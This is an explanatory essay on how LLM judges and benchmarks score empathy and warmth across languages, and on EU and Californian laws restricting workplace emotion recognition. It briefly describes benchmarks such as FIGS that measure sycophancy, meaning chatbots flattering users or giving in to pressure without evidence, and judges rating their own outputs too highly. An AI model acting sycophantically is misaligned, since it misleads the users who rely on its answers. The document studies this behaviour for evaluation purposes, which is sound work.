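An LLM judge will accept text in almost any major language, so it is easy to assume that it applies one standard to all of them. Chorna (2026), in *SPLIT*, tested this with 500 requests for emotional support, on subjects such as panic, loneliness and having to flee one's home. GPT-4o wrote the requests in English and Ukrainian. Three chatbots answered them in both languages, and a "jury" of GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated the 3,000 replies from 1 to 5. A native Ukrainian speaker with near-native English rated a random 300. Averaging over the three chatbots gives these results:

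| Quality | Human, English | Human, Ukrainian | Jury, English | Jury, Ukrainian | Correlation of human and jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic accuracy | 3.43 | 2.95 | 3.56 | 3.45 | 0.20 |
| Linguistic naturalness | 3.64 | 2.77 | 3.69 | 3.82 | 0.15 |
| Cultural grounding | 3.50 | 2.80 | 2.70 | 3.42 | −0.10 |

The human rater scored the replies as clearly less empathic in Ukrainian than in English, but the jury's scores hardly differed. On cultural grounding, which asks whether a reply takes account of the user's language and background, the human's and the jury's scores moved in opposite directions from English to Ukrainian. The jury scored English replies 0.80 points lower than the human did and Ukrainian replies 0.62 points higher, so in the equation above, a is about 1.4 points higher for Ukrainian than for English. Chorna gives the jury's overall error on this quality as −0.11,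 which is small only because the errors in the two languages nearly cancel out.

The correlation of −0.10 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and it may understate how well the jury agrees with the human. It combines the two languages, so the opposite shifts in the averages would lower it even if the human and the jury agreed moderately about which Ukrainian replies were best. Calculating the correlation separately for each language would show whether this happened. The jury's ratings may have shifted because a Ukrainian request signals the user's background, so a reply that mentions Ukraine looks "grounded", whereas an English request may offer no culture to mention.

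The study's main weakness is that one person supplied all the human ratings. Another Ukrainian speaker might have disagreed. The rater's standard may also have changed between languages, since people notice stilted phrases more easily in their native language. Replies that sounded natural to the rater in English might have irritated a native English speaker. We can be fairly confident that the human and the jury applied different standards across the two languages, but less confident that the error was entirely in the jury's ratings.

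### Judges in other languages

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six judges with each other. Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's replies, including whether the reply was safe, whether it refused the request and whether it was culturally sensitive. The judges assessed both the original English replies and translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

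For requests about violence and other obvious harms, the judges agreed closely on whether the chatbot had refused (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89 to 0.93, depending on the language), but their agreement on cultural sensitivity was about what chance would produce (−0.04 to 0.03). For requests about matters such as credit scores and visas, agreement on cultural sensitivity was low (0.10 to 0.25), and agreement on safety was even lower, at slightly below zero. The criterion with the least agreement therefore depends on the subject, though judges again agree more closely on a visible event such as a refusal.

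The same study also tested whether each judge rated a reply the same way after it was translated. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one English reply safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings that the English original also lacked. It also applied "cultural sensitivity" inconsistently across the two languages, sometimes checking for any reference to the user's culture and sometimes for stereotypes or discrimination. A company that compared the two sets of scores would therefore be comparing measurements of different things. Some of the other rating changes may have been justified, since the replies were translated with Google Translate, which could have altered their tone.

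LLM judges can rate simple qualities well in a language other than English. Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026), in *REGARD*, had 15 annotators rate 300 Russian texts in which chatbots gave opinions on people, places and events from the former Soviet Union. The average scores of two LLM judges correlated with the annotators' at 0.85 for how positive a text was, 0.57 for emotional intensity and 0.51 for how powerful the subject seemed, but the annotators also agreed much less with each other on the last two.

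In one exception, the judges gave a diplomatic text about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan 0.90 out of 1 for positivity, while the annotators, who apparently noticed some ambivalence, gave it 0.43. The judges also took praise such as "enormous contribution" as a sign of emotional intensity in a text the annotators found fairly calm. Chetvergov and colleagues think the judges were responding to evaluative words on the surface. All the texts were in Russian, so the study can't show whether the judges would treat English texts the same way.

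### When restraint looks like coldness

Suppose Maria and Tom work in an office in Osaka or Helsinki where people consider it intrusive to name a colleague's grief. After Tom's father dies, Maria writes: "It has turned cold this week. Please don't hurry back. I have taken your Thursday meetings." Tom understands that she has been thinking about him and is relieved not to have to discuss his feelings. But the message names no emotion, states no understanding of his experience and asks no question. A judge using Sharma and colleagues' three components would probably give it a total of 0 or 1 out of 6, while "I'm heartbroken for you, you must feel so lost" would score well but make Tom uncomfortable.

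Translating the rubric into perfect Japanese or Finnish wouldn't help, because it would still reward explicit statements of feeling. Bryant describes four kinds of equivalence needed to move a task between languages. Linguistic equivalence means the words match, which translators can check by translating them back. Functional equivalence means the instructions lead people to do the same thing, cultural equivalence means people interpret the concepts in the same way, and metric equivalence means the task is equally difficult in both languages. A translated empathy rubric usually has only linguistic equivalence. In Tom's office, it measures willingness to talk about feelings, which doesn't reliably show whether anyone feels understood.

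This may already affect published comparisons. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) told four chatbots about users' age, gender and culture and had them reply to accounts of emotional experiences. An automatic scorer based on Sharma and colleagues' framework rated the replies. When the researchers added one characteristic at a time, scores were lowest for users from "Confucian" cultures. The chatbots may have given these users worse support, or they may have adopted a more reserved style that some of the users would prefer but the scorer rates lower. The scores don't show which happened, because no one from those cultures rated the replies.

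Restraint is sometimes evasion, so a judge shouldn't automatically reward it either. In Chetvergov and colleagues' study, YandexGPT answered a question about the 1988 earthquake in Armenia by stressing the importance of earthquake safety and remembering the lessons of the past. Gemma wrote of immeasurable suffering and a wound in the memory of generations. The judges rated YandexGPT's text 0.60 for emotional intensity and Gemma's 0.95. Some readers might find the calmer text more dignified, but one of the judges also flagged 55% of YandexGPT's answers across all subjects as generic, so a low intensity score could reflect either tact or a stock answer.

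Only people who know the local conventions can make that distinction, and ideally they would be the people who received the replies. A developer could show them pairs of replies in their own language, ask which one made them feel more understood, and check how often the judge agrees. This would test whether the judge ranks replies correctly within each language. Comparing the *level* of empathy between languages is harder, because recipients in one country may give a 5 out of politeness where recipients in another would give a 4 for the same experience. The charity with two helplines could use the paired test to decide which of its Ukrainian volunteers need help, but it would still not know whether the half-point gap between the helplines came from the volunteers, the callers or the judge.

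## Which emotion ratings does the law forbid, and why?

Legislators have concentrated on employers, who may turn down an applicant or discipline a member of staff because they misread an empathy score. A charity that misreads one may only send volunteers on a course they don't need. Since 2 February 2025, the European Union has banned most AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from their faces, voices or other bodily signals. California enacted its own ban in September 2026 to protect employees. It isn't limited to bodily signals, so it may also cover some software that scores written messages.

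### The conditions of the EU ban

The EU ban is in Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies to vendors who sell such systems and to employers and schools that use them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets each condition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the ban means.

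The ban covers only systems that infer emotions, not those that just record expressions. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, but a shop may not use software that concludes from a missing smile that a cashier is unhappy. The Commission reads "emotions" broadly and includes intentions, which Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention. An interview tool that scores how sincere an applicant's voice sounds would probably be banned because it claims to infer what the applicant feels or intends. Pain and tiredness are physical states rather than emotions, so employers may use software that warns a lorry driver who is nodding off.

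A vendor can't avoid the ban just by saying that its software rates what people display rather than what they feel. That distinction resembles the one between a smile and happiness, but the European Commission's guidelines also cover software that finds a person to be showing an angry attitude. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission takes the same view of attitudes in its guidelines on high-risk systems. A disclaimer like Affectiva's, that its software reports what an outside observer would say the face was showing, probably wouldn't help if the output were still the word "angry".

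Some borderline cases remain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that people can mistake expressions of pain or tiredness for emotions, and that the guidelines don't distinguish emotions from moods. The ban probably wouldn't apply to a shop that used a smile counter to penalise cashiers who smile too little, because the counter wouldn't infer what they feel. The cashiers might still find this more oppressive than an emotion score that nobody acted on.

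For the ban to apply, the system must also work from biometric data. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 5(1)(f) doesn't state this requirement, but the Commission applies the definition to the ban so that it covers the same kind of system as the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as face, voice, gait, heartbeat or typing rhythm. The ban therefore covers software that infers from the way Maria types that she is upset, but not software that infers this from the words she typed.

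This exclusion of written text depends on the Commission's non-binding interpretation of an article that mentions only "AI systems to infer emotions". A court could read those words literally and apply the ban to text, although the Act's preamble supports the Commission's interpretation. It is also unclear whether the ban applies when a call centre transcribes its calls and has an LLM judge rate the transcripts. The transcripts aren't biometric data, but the software has to process voices to produce them, and the guidelines don't discuss this case.

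The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include offices, vehicles and video calls. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees, so companies may not use emotion recognition in recruitment or during a probationary period. Software that infers a team's mood from video calls is banned even if the aim is to prevent conflict. In education, a university may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but may not use the same recordings to infer whether they are anxious or interested.

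The European Commission's guidelines allow call centres and other employers to use emotion recognition for training if the human resources department doesn't see the results and the results can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. The guidelines also allow schools to use it in role-play for trainee actors or teachers if it doesn't affect their marks.

The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. Therapeutic use requires a certified medical device. Employers may help autistic staff with software that interprets colleagues' emotions, but they may not use such software to check staff for burnout or depression, or to monitor their general well-being. The safety exception applies to protecting life and health, not to preventing theft or fraud. An employer could monitor the anxiety of someone operating a dangerous machine, but only if no less intrusive method would work. The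 employer could not use the results to judge that person's performance.

### Weak science and unequal power

*Recital 44*, part of the Act's preamble, gives two reasons for the ban. The first is serious concern about the science of emotion recognition. The recital lists its main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which match the first three of Barrett and colleagues' four criteria for inferring an emotion from a face. It also notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The second reason is the imbalance of power at work and in education. For example, an applicant who refuses to let software analyse her face may lose the job. Given this imbalance, intrusive software could lead to unfair treatment.

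Weak science alone would not explain why the ban covers only workplaces and schools, since faces are no easier to read in shops and airports. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, objects that the Act expresses serious doubts about emotion recognition but bans it only in very limited cases, and calls this a reversal of the precautionary principle. One answer is that a customer who dislikes a shop's cameras can go elsewhere, while a worker would lose her wages by leaving. This answer is reasonable for shops but poor for border posts and police stations, where people have even less choice than at work. The exceptions have a similar weakness, because a program that mistakes concentration for anxiety will also do so when the person it rates is working beside a tank of chemicals.

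Unequal power alone does not explain the ban either, because it would also justify banning the smile counter or an LLM that infers employees' moods from their emails.

Supporters of the technology make a different objection. The Genetic Literacy Project's *EU poised to crack down on AI 'emotion recognition' capability, fearing abuse* (2023) argues that critics contradict themselves when they call emotion recognition both shockingly invasive and ineffective, because software that can't read emotions can't invade anyone's inner life. But an employee whom a program wrongly labels angry has still had a camera on her face all day, and her manager may still act on the label. Even perfect accuracy would not remove the case for the ban. More accurate software would weaken the scientific objection but make the loss of privacy worse, because an employee could no longer keep her anger to herself.

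### Budapest Bank and the systems that remain legal

Hungary's data protection authority acted against emotion software before the AI Act existed, using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In 2022, it fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, more than €600,000, for analysing recordings of customer service calls. Each night, the bank's software searched new recordings for keywords and estimated the callers' emotional state. It then ranked the calls so staff could ring back customers who seemed angry or dissatisfied. The bank had not told callers about the analysis or given them a workable way to object, even though its own assessment had found a high risk to their rights.

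The case was a forerunner of the AI Act's rules, but Article 5(1)(f) would not ban what the bank mainly did, because the callers were customers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover call centres that analyse customers' voices for anger, for example to help staff cope with angry callers. The ban would apply if the bank used the same recordings to infer whether its own staff were angry. The GDPR still matters for customers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system outside the Act's bans may still be unlawful under that law.

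The AI Act classes the emotion recognition systems that it permits as high-risk, so vendors must manage risks, document how their systems work, allow for human oversight and state how accurate they are. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but left the wording of the emotion ban unchanged. Systems already on the market in December 2027 will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor therefore has an incentive to release its product before the deadline and then leave the design alone, even if later research would have improved it.

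It is also uncertain how much buyers will learn from the accuracy requirement, because the Act doesn't specify whether a vendor should compare its output with actors' instructions, viewers' labels or what people report feeling. For example, a vendor might be able to advertise 80% accuracy to a shop that wants to know which customers are annoyed, even if that figure comes from tests on posed faces.

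Organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with no grace period for existing systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, organisations must inform people no later than their first exposure. The duty covers later analysis of recordings as well as live analysis, so it would now apply to a bank that scored its calls overnight. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The rule doesn't require organisations to explain what the system is for, though the GDPR generally requires them to say why they process personal data.

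### California's AB 1883

California's AB 1883 passed the state Senate by 29 votes to 9, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1883* (2026), and became law on 30 September 2026. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), employers may not use a workplace surveillance tool with AI on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". They also may not use such tools to collect neural data, which come from measuring nervous system activity. The law doesn't state when it takes effect, but California laws generally do so on 1 January of the following year, according to the legal summary *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. For AB 1883, that would be 1 January 2027.

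The California law defines a workplace surveillance tool broadly, as any system, application, instrument or device that collects, or helps collect, "employee data, activities, communications, actions, biometrics, or behaviors" by means other than a person's direct observation. Because the definition isn't limited to biometrics, it doesn't exclude written text as the EU ban does. An employer who uses AI to infer from chat messages that an employee is frustrated would probably break the California law but, on the Commission's reading, not the EU ban.

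California's law is narrower in other respects. It defines an employee as "a person employed by an employer", which seems to leave out job applicants, and it doesn't protect students. It does cover public employers, including cities and state universities.

Earlier drafts went further, restricting facial recognition, analysis of how workers walk, and inferences about matters such as religion and disability. A California State Assembly committee analysing one of these drafts called the practices it covered "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable", which resembles the EU's reasoning. Some descriptions published before the law was final mention parts that lawmakers later removed. For example, Senate amendments took out employees' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

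The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and can seek court orders and punitive damages as well as a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a call centre scored 200 agents and each agent counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $100,000. If each call counted as one and each agent took 40 calls a day, the maximum would be $4 million a day.

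The one clear exemption lets employers use these tools in work on aircraft for the national airspace, or on products and services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. The use must be reasonably necessary to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract, so a defence contractor isn't exempt simply because it makes weapons.

The safety provision is harder to interpret. It says the section doesn't prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that employers may infer emotions whenever safety requires it. It could also mean that they may use surveillance tools for safety or any other purpose, as long as the tools don't infer emotions. The committee analysis supports the second, stricter reading, because the draft it describes allowed safety tools only if they didn't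 infer emotions. But the legislature then changed the wording, and a court might treat the change as deliberate. An employer who wants to monitor a crane operator's anxiety therefore has a clearer answer in the EU, where this may be legal under strict conditions.

### The case for emotion software at work

Employers and vendors see several uses for emotion recognition. The European Commission's guidelines mention recruitment, detecting boredom, and applications meant to improve well-being. They cite a magazine article in which backers of workplace brain scanning claim it will make workers happier and more productive. A California State Assembly committee describes webcams that record facial expressions and body movements to check whether employees are paying attention.

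Some of these uses could benefit employees. A manager who knew that an agent had just had five distressing calls could offer her a break, and private feedback could help a new agent notice that he sounds impatient. The EU's exception for training allows the feedback, as long as it doesn't affect his job. The manager could learn about the distressing calls from the customers' words or by asking the agent.

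The best argument for software is probably that supervisors already judge whether agents sound irritable, usually from a few calls and with biases of their own, whereas software could apply the same standard to every call. But that standard could be wrong. If a program shared the bias that Rhue found in older face software, it would tend to rate Black employees as angrier throughout the company. A biased supervisor affects fewer people, and they can more easily complain to someone who disagrees.

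Employers in California objected to AB 1883 more broadly. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) said the bill severely restrained safety and management tools, such as productivity monitoring and control of access to worksites. The enacted text does not support this, because employers may keep both kinds of tool unless they use AI to infer emotional states or collect neural data. Employers have a better case on safety. A hospital might want software that listens for aggressive patients in its emergency department, but the microphones would also pick up nurses. The EU guidelines allow this if the system isn't aimed at staff and the hospital takes precautions to protect them. AB 1883 has no such exception, so the hospital would have to argue that it was not using the software "on employees".

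No authority appears to have announced a fine under the EU's emotion ban by early December 2026, and California's law has probably not yet taken effect, so there is little enforcement to judge either law by. The Dutch data protection authority asked for public comments on how to interpret the EU ban in October 2024, and an American privacy organisation responded with *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024). The lack of fines is weak evidence that employers have stopped using banned software, because workers often can't tell what a program infers from their calls.

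### Three cases

Suppose an insurer uses voice software to score its call-centre agents for anger. It also uses an LLM judge to rate the empathy of its employees' emails to customers and of its chatbot's replies.

| | EU emotion ban | Other EU rules | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' voices | Applies, except for training that can't affect their jobs | GDPR | Applies, with no exception for training |
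| Employees' emails | Does not apply, on the Commission's reading | GDPR; high-risk duties from December 2027 if the insurer uses the scores to evaluate staff | Depends on what the judge infers |
| Chatbot's replies | Does not apply | No specific rule for the rating | Does not apply |

The voice score is the easiest case because it infers an emotion from biometric data at work, and the insurer has no medical or safety reason for it. If the insurer scored only the customers' voices, the EU would allow it, provided the insurer informed them and complied with the GDPR. The answer in California would be less certain. Its law forbids inferring "an individual's" emotional state, not just an employee's, when an employer uses the tool on employees. Software that measured callers' anger in order to rank the agents who spoke to them might therefore be covered. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes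 AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* describes the ban as covering an employee's emotional state, which suggests a narrower reading.

The emails fall outside the EU ban because the judge's only input is text. For the same reason, the judge isn't an emotion recognition system under the Act, so Article 50(3) doesn't require the insurer to tell employees about it. But the Act has a separate high-risk category for AI that monitors or evaluates workers. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* lists assessing performance and monitoring behaviour among the Commission's examples. From December 2027, an empathy score that affected an employee's promotion would therefore probably bring high-risk duties. EU countries may also adopt stricter rules to protect workers.

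In California, the answer may depend on the rubric. Suppose Maria, who handles complaints, writes to a customer, "I can see how frustrating this delay has been." Under one rubric, the judge rates how much the writer cares about the customer. That requires inferring Maria's emotional state, which the law forbids if the judge counts as part of a surveillance tool. Under another, the judge rates whether the reply acknowledges the customer's feelings. This concerns only Maria's words, so the insurer could argue that it is rating a skill. But the judge still has to recognise that the customer was frustrated, and the customer is also "an individual", so this rating may be forbidden too. The insurer might also argue that its mail server collects the emails and the judge only reads them, but the definition of a surveillance tool includes systems that help to collect communications. Courts have not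 yet interpreted these provisions.

The chatbot's replies fall outside both laws. The EU ban protects natural persons from inferences about their emotions, and AB 1883 protects employees from their employers' tools. A chatbot is neither a natural person nor an employee, and its replies contain no biometric data. The imbalance of power at work is also irrelevant, because the chatbot won't lose wages or a promotion over a score of 2 out of 5. Nor does it have private feelings of the kind these laws were written to protect. If human agents wrote some of the replies, the insurer would again be rating employees' messages, with the legal consequences described above.

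The concern about weak science still applies to the chatbot's score. An LLM judge can be unreliable, measure tenderness instead of understanding, or apply different standards in English and Ukrainian. These faults match the problems Recital 44 lists for emotion recognition, but they affect different people. A customer may trust a chatbot because the insurer advertises its high empathy score, or the insurer may rely on the score and choose a chatbot that leaves customers feeling ignored. General rules against misleading advertising might help with the first problem. For the second, neither the EU's emotion ban nor AB 1883 requires the insurer to check whether the score measures empathy before using it to choose a chatbot.

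## What does a warmth score for a model measure?

Suppose Tom tells a chatbot about reaching for the phone after his father's death, and the chatbot replies with the same words Maria used. A trained coder would give both messages the same score. But Maria's message gives Tom some evidence of what she feels, and nobody knows how to check whether a language model feels anything.

A warmth score for the chatbot could therefore measure displayed warmth, perceived warmth or the effect on Tom, such as whether he sleeps better or rings his sister. A reply could easily do well on the first two and badly on the third, for example if Tom enjoys the chatbot's company so much that he stops ringing his sister.

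### Is it empathy if nobody feels it?

The answer depends partly on which of Nook and Zaki's three processes "empathy" refers to. A model without feelings can't share someone's feelings, but it may be able to work out what they are. Whether it can be concerned for Tom is harder to say, because concern seems to require wanting him to feel better, and a model may not want anything.

The psychologist Anat Perry argued in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) that people value human empathy partly because it requires effort from the other person. In *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues focused more on how a chatbot's messages make people feel. They saw serious pitfalls but thought simulated empathy could improve people's lives and avoid some of the biases of human empathy. Both sides can accept that Tom took comfort from the reply. But in Perry's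 view, the reply's empathy depends partly on who wrote it, so a score based on the text alone would be incomplete.

Some rubrics avoid this question by rewarding models for claiming to have feelings. Sharma and colleagues' scheme gives a chatbot the top mark for an emotional reaction if it writes "I feel really sad for you", even though that statement may be false.

In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write short speeches in which a doctor tells a patient about a diagnosis. The same two models then scored the speeches from 1 to 3. The top mark for affective empathy went to a speech that "genuinely shares in and validates the speaker's emotional state". A judge that has only text can't tell whether the sharing is genuine. The prompts gave the patient's age, education and illness but nothing the patient had said or felt, so the judge had to guess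 what emotional state the doctor was supposed to share.

### The same words from a person or a machine

People often rate models' messages as more empathic than human ones. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues showed people replies to posts about work, parenting, relationships and other sources of anxiety or anger. Some replies were written by people and others by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral. In two studies, with 192 and 202 participants, the models' replies consistently received higher empathy ratings.

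The raters were onlookers, so their ratings measure how empathic a reply looks more than whether it helps the person who posted. The models also wrote in distinct and predictable styles, recognizable by their punctuation, emojis and words. The raters may have been responding to those styles, to a better grasp of the problem, or to both.

The ratings change when people are told who wrote the message. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak varied the author and the label separately, so some people received an AI's message labelled as human and others a human's message labelled as AI. The AI's messages made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*,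 found the same effect of the label across nine studies. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing feelings and caring, the parts of empathy a machine is least likely to have.

These results are compatible because Lee and colleagues' comparison is mostly about the words, while the label experiments show that perceived empathy also depends on what readers believe about the author. An LLM judge given only the text will score the message the same under either label, so its score can't match both groups' ratings. A company that wants to know how its chatbot comes across should therefore ask people who know they are talking to a chatbot.

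The label effect can make a customer feel less understood today, even if it is a prejudice that will fade as people get used to chatbots. The text-only score may be the fairer measure of the writing, but it leaves out this effect on the customer.

### How benchmarks grade warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. This is a definition of perceived warmth, but their main measure is a statistic calculated from the text. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, explains how it works. GPT-2, an early language model, estimates how likely a text is to follow the words "The friend said" and how likely it is to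 follow "The stranger said":

warmth = log P(text | "The friend said") − log P(text | "The stranger said")

A high score means that the text resembles what friends say in GPT-2's training data. The measure takes little compute and doesn't need a rubric, but friends also swear, gossip and talk about football, so a text could score high for reasons other than warmth.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, tested this statistic against human judgments of empathy. For each question, they generated replies that differed in empathy, and three to five people rated each reply. The statistic picked the reply that people found more empathic in only 31% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as judges, picked the same reply as people in 78% and 80% of pairs.

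A result so far below chance suggests that the statistic was picking up something negatively correlated with empathy in these pairs. It may have been length or formality, since a polished paragraph of sympathy doesn't sound much like a friend talking. But the statistic was designed to measure warmth, which is a different construct from empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate their models' outputs, and the raters found the warm versions warmer. This result is a good reason not to use the statistic as an empathy score, but it doesn't show that their warm models weren't warm.

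Newer benchmarks mostly use LLM judges with detailed rubrics. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores warmth separately from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when the evidence doesn't support it. One language model plays a user who sends a chatbot five messages, often repeating a request or pushing back. A second, GLM-5.3-Flash, then gives the whole conversation two scores from 1 (a pass) to 4.

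The sycophancy score covers behavior such as giving in to pressure without new evidence. The other score, calibrated validation, covers whether the chatbot acknowledges what the user has shared, describes it accurately and leaves personal decisions to the user. The judge has to ignore the warm words and decide whether the rest of the reply addresses this particular user. That should catch the generic condolence that Maria could have sent to anyone, which a simpler warmth rubric might reward.

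Separate scores matter because some earlier benchmarks treated acknowledging a user's feelings as a sign of sycophancy. If a user has just been humiliated for saying they believe the earth is flat, a chatbot can say that the earth is round and still acknowledge that the humiliation hurt. A benchmark that penalised that acknowledgement would favour colder chatbots.

On conversations held back for testing, the judge's weighted kappa with human labels was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for validation. On the set used to validate the judge, it was 0.75 and 0.70, compared with about 0.60 between human raters. This is reasonable agreement about displayed behaviour, but it can't show that users felt acknowledged, because a program played every user.

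Huang and colleagues argue against relying on human ratings at all. They estimate that people's judgments of emotional support correlate with each other at only about 0.45, which would make them a poor standard for judging a machine. They propose instead to check whether judge models from different companies agree, and whether the scores reproduce a known ordering of weaker and stronger models. Across 49 models, repeat runs of their main judge differed by about 0.1 points on a 10-point scale, while different judges differed by about 1.4. A developer who only reran one judge would therefore think the scores are far more precise than they are.

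Their criticism of human ratings is fair, but judges can still agree because they share a bias. Huang and colleagues rewrote the rubric so that judges could count specific things in a reply, which cut disagreement between strong judges by 85%. The drawback is that the things easiest to count may not be the ones that help, as Elliott and colleagues found with therapists' empathic reflections.

### Scores with no room at the top

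She, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *EmplifAI*, compared a judge with human raters on Japanese conversations between someone with a chronic illness and a supporter. Several models each wrote 100 short conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including empathy, fluency and harmlessness, and three crowd workers rated each conversation on the same scale. The results for general empathy were:

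| Model that wrote the conversations | Judge's average | Crowd workers' average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | None (the judge's scores were all 5) |
| DeepSeek (distilled, 32B) | 4.25 | 4.04 | 0.72 |
| LLM-jp (fine-tuned) | 2.47 | 3.27 | 0.61 |
| Swallow (fine-tuned) | 2.30 | 3.16 | 0.46 |

The judge gave o3-pro between 4.97 and 5 on all seven qualities, while the crowd workers gave it between 3.87 and 4.57. But the judge scored the two weakest models lower than the workers did, so general leniency doesn't explain its high scores for o3-pro. It exaggerated the differences between models, spreading them over 2.7 points, compared with less than 0.9 for the workers.

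Crowd workers rated o3-pro and DeepSeek almost equally for empathy and put DeepSeek slightly ahead on harmlessness and on giving patients a sense of security. These gaps were small enough to be due to chance. But the judge's scores put o3-pro clearly ahead.

On the four qualities where the judge's scores for o3-pro varied enough to calculate a correlation, it ranged from −0.04 to 0.16. These correlations are low but not very informative. If the judge scored in whole points, an average of 4.97 over 100 conversations means that at most three of them got less than 5, so one or two conversations could have determined each correlation. The main problem is that the judge hardly distinguished between o3-pro's replies, although people did.

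She and colleagues looked at the conversations where the judge and the crowd workers disagreed most. The workers seemed to want the supporter to recognise the patient's distress, whereas o3-pro tended to move on to solutions. For instance, it pointed out a patient's mistake and said that it wasn't too late to correct it. When the researchers asked Gemini to explain its scores, it mentioned politeness, accuracy and suitable advice. (A model's explanation of a score may not describe how it arrived at it.)

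The researchers suspect that Gemini 2.5 Flash was too weak to judge o3-pro, and recommend using judges that could outperform the models they rate. Alternatively, the top level of the rubric may have been too easy to reach, in which case a stronger judge might also give everything a 5. Asking the judge to choose between two replies would help distinguish these explanations, because it couldn't give both full marks.

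Yao and colleagues found a different pattern with their two judges, GPT-4o and Claude. GPT-4o scored its own speeches significantly higher than four human annotators did, for both affective and cognitive empathy and in every patient group they compared. Claude's scores for the same speeches did not differ significantly from the annotators'. GPT-4o also rated its own speeches higher for affective empathy than it rated Claude's, while Claude rated its own lower than GPT-4o's. A company that uses one model both to write replies and to grade them may therefore get scores that are too high or too low.

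Both judges' scores were further from the human average when the annotators disagreed. Yao and colleagues conclude that models perform worst where people lack a consensus. That may be right, but a three-point scale would produce some of this pattern by itself. Suppose a judge gives nearly every speech a 3, the top score. If four annotators also give a speech 3, the gap is zero. If two of them give it 3 and two give it 2, their average is 2.5 and the gap is half a point. Any disagreement pulls the annotators' average below 3, so the gap grows even if the judge scores every speech the same.

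The annotators in the small human check were members of the research team, and each rated only 10 speeches per group. They found the speeches to African women less affectively empathic than those to European women, but neither judge's scores differed significantly between the two groups.

### One reply or a whole model

Badawi and colleagues' judges were better at ranking chatbots than at rating single replies, and the same gap appears with qualities other than empathy. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compares people's ratings of 300 replies with those of three LLM judges. Its closest measure to warmth is "responsiveness", which covers adapting to users and building rapport.

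The correlation between judges' and people's ratings of single replies ranged from 0.14 for deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment) to 0.60 for guardedness (caution and refusals). Averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models raised the correlation to 0.38 for deference, 0.62 for responsiveness and 0.78 for guardedness. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the replies were chosen to cover a wide range of the judges' scores.

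Human inconsistency explains only part of the low agreement on single replies. The reliability of the human ratings was 0.20 for deference and 0.43 for guardedness. A judge that perfectly matched the quality people were trying to rate would correlate with their ratings at no more than the square root of the reliability:

deference: √0.20 ≈ 0.45

guardedness: √0.43 ≈ 0.66

The judges' 0.60 for guardedness is close to the maximum, but their 0.14 for deference is far below it.

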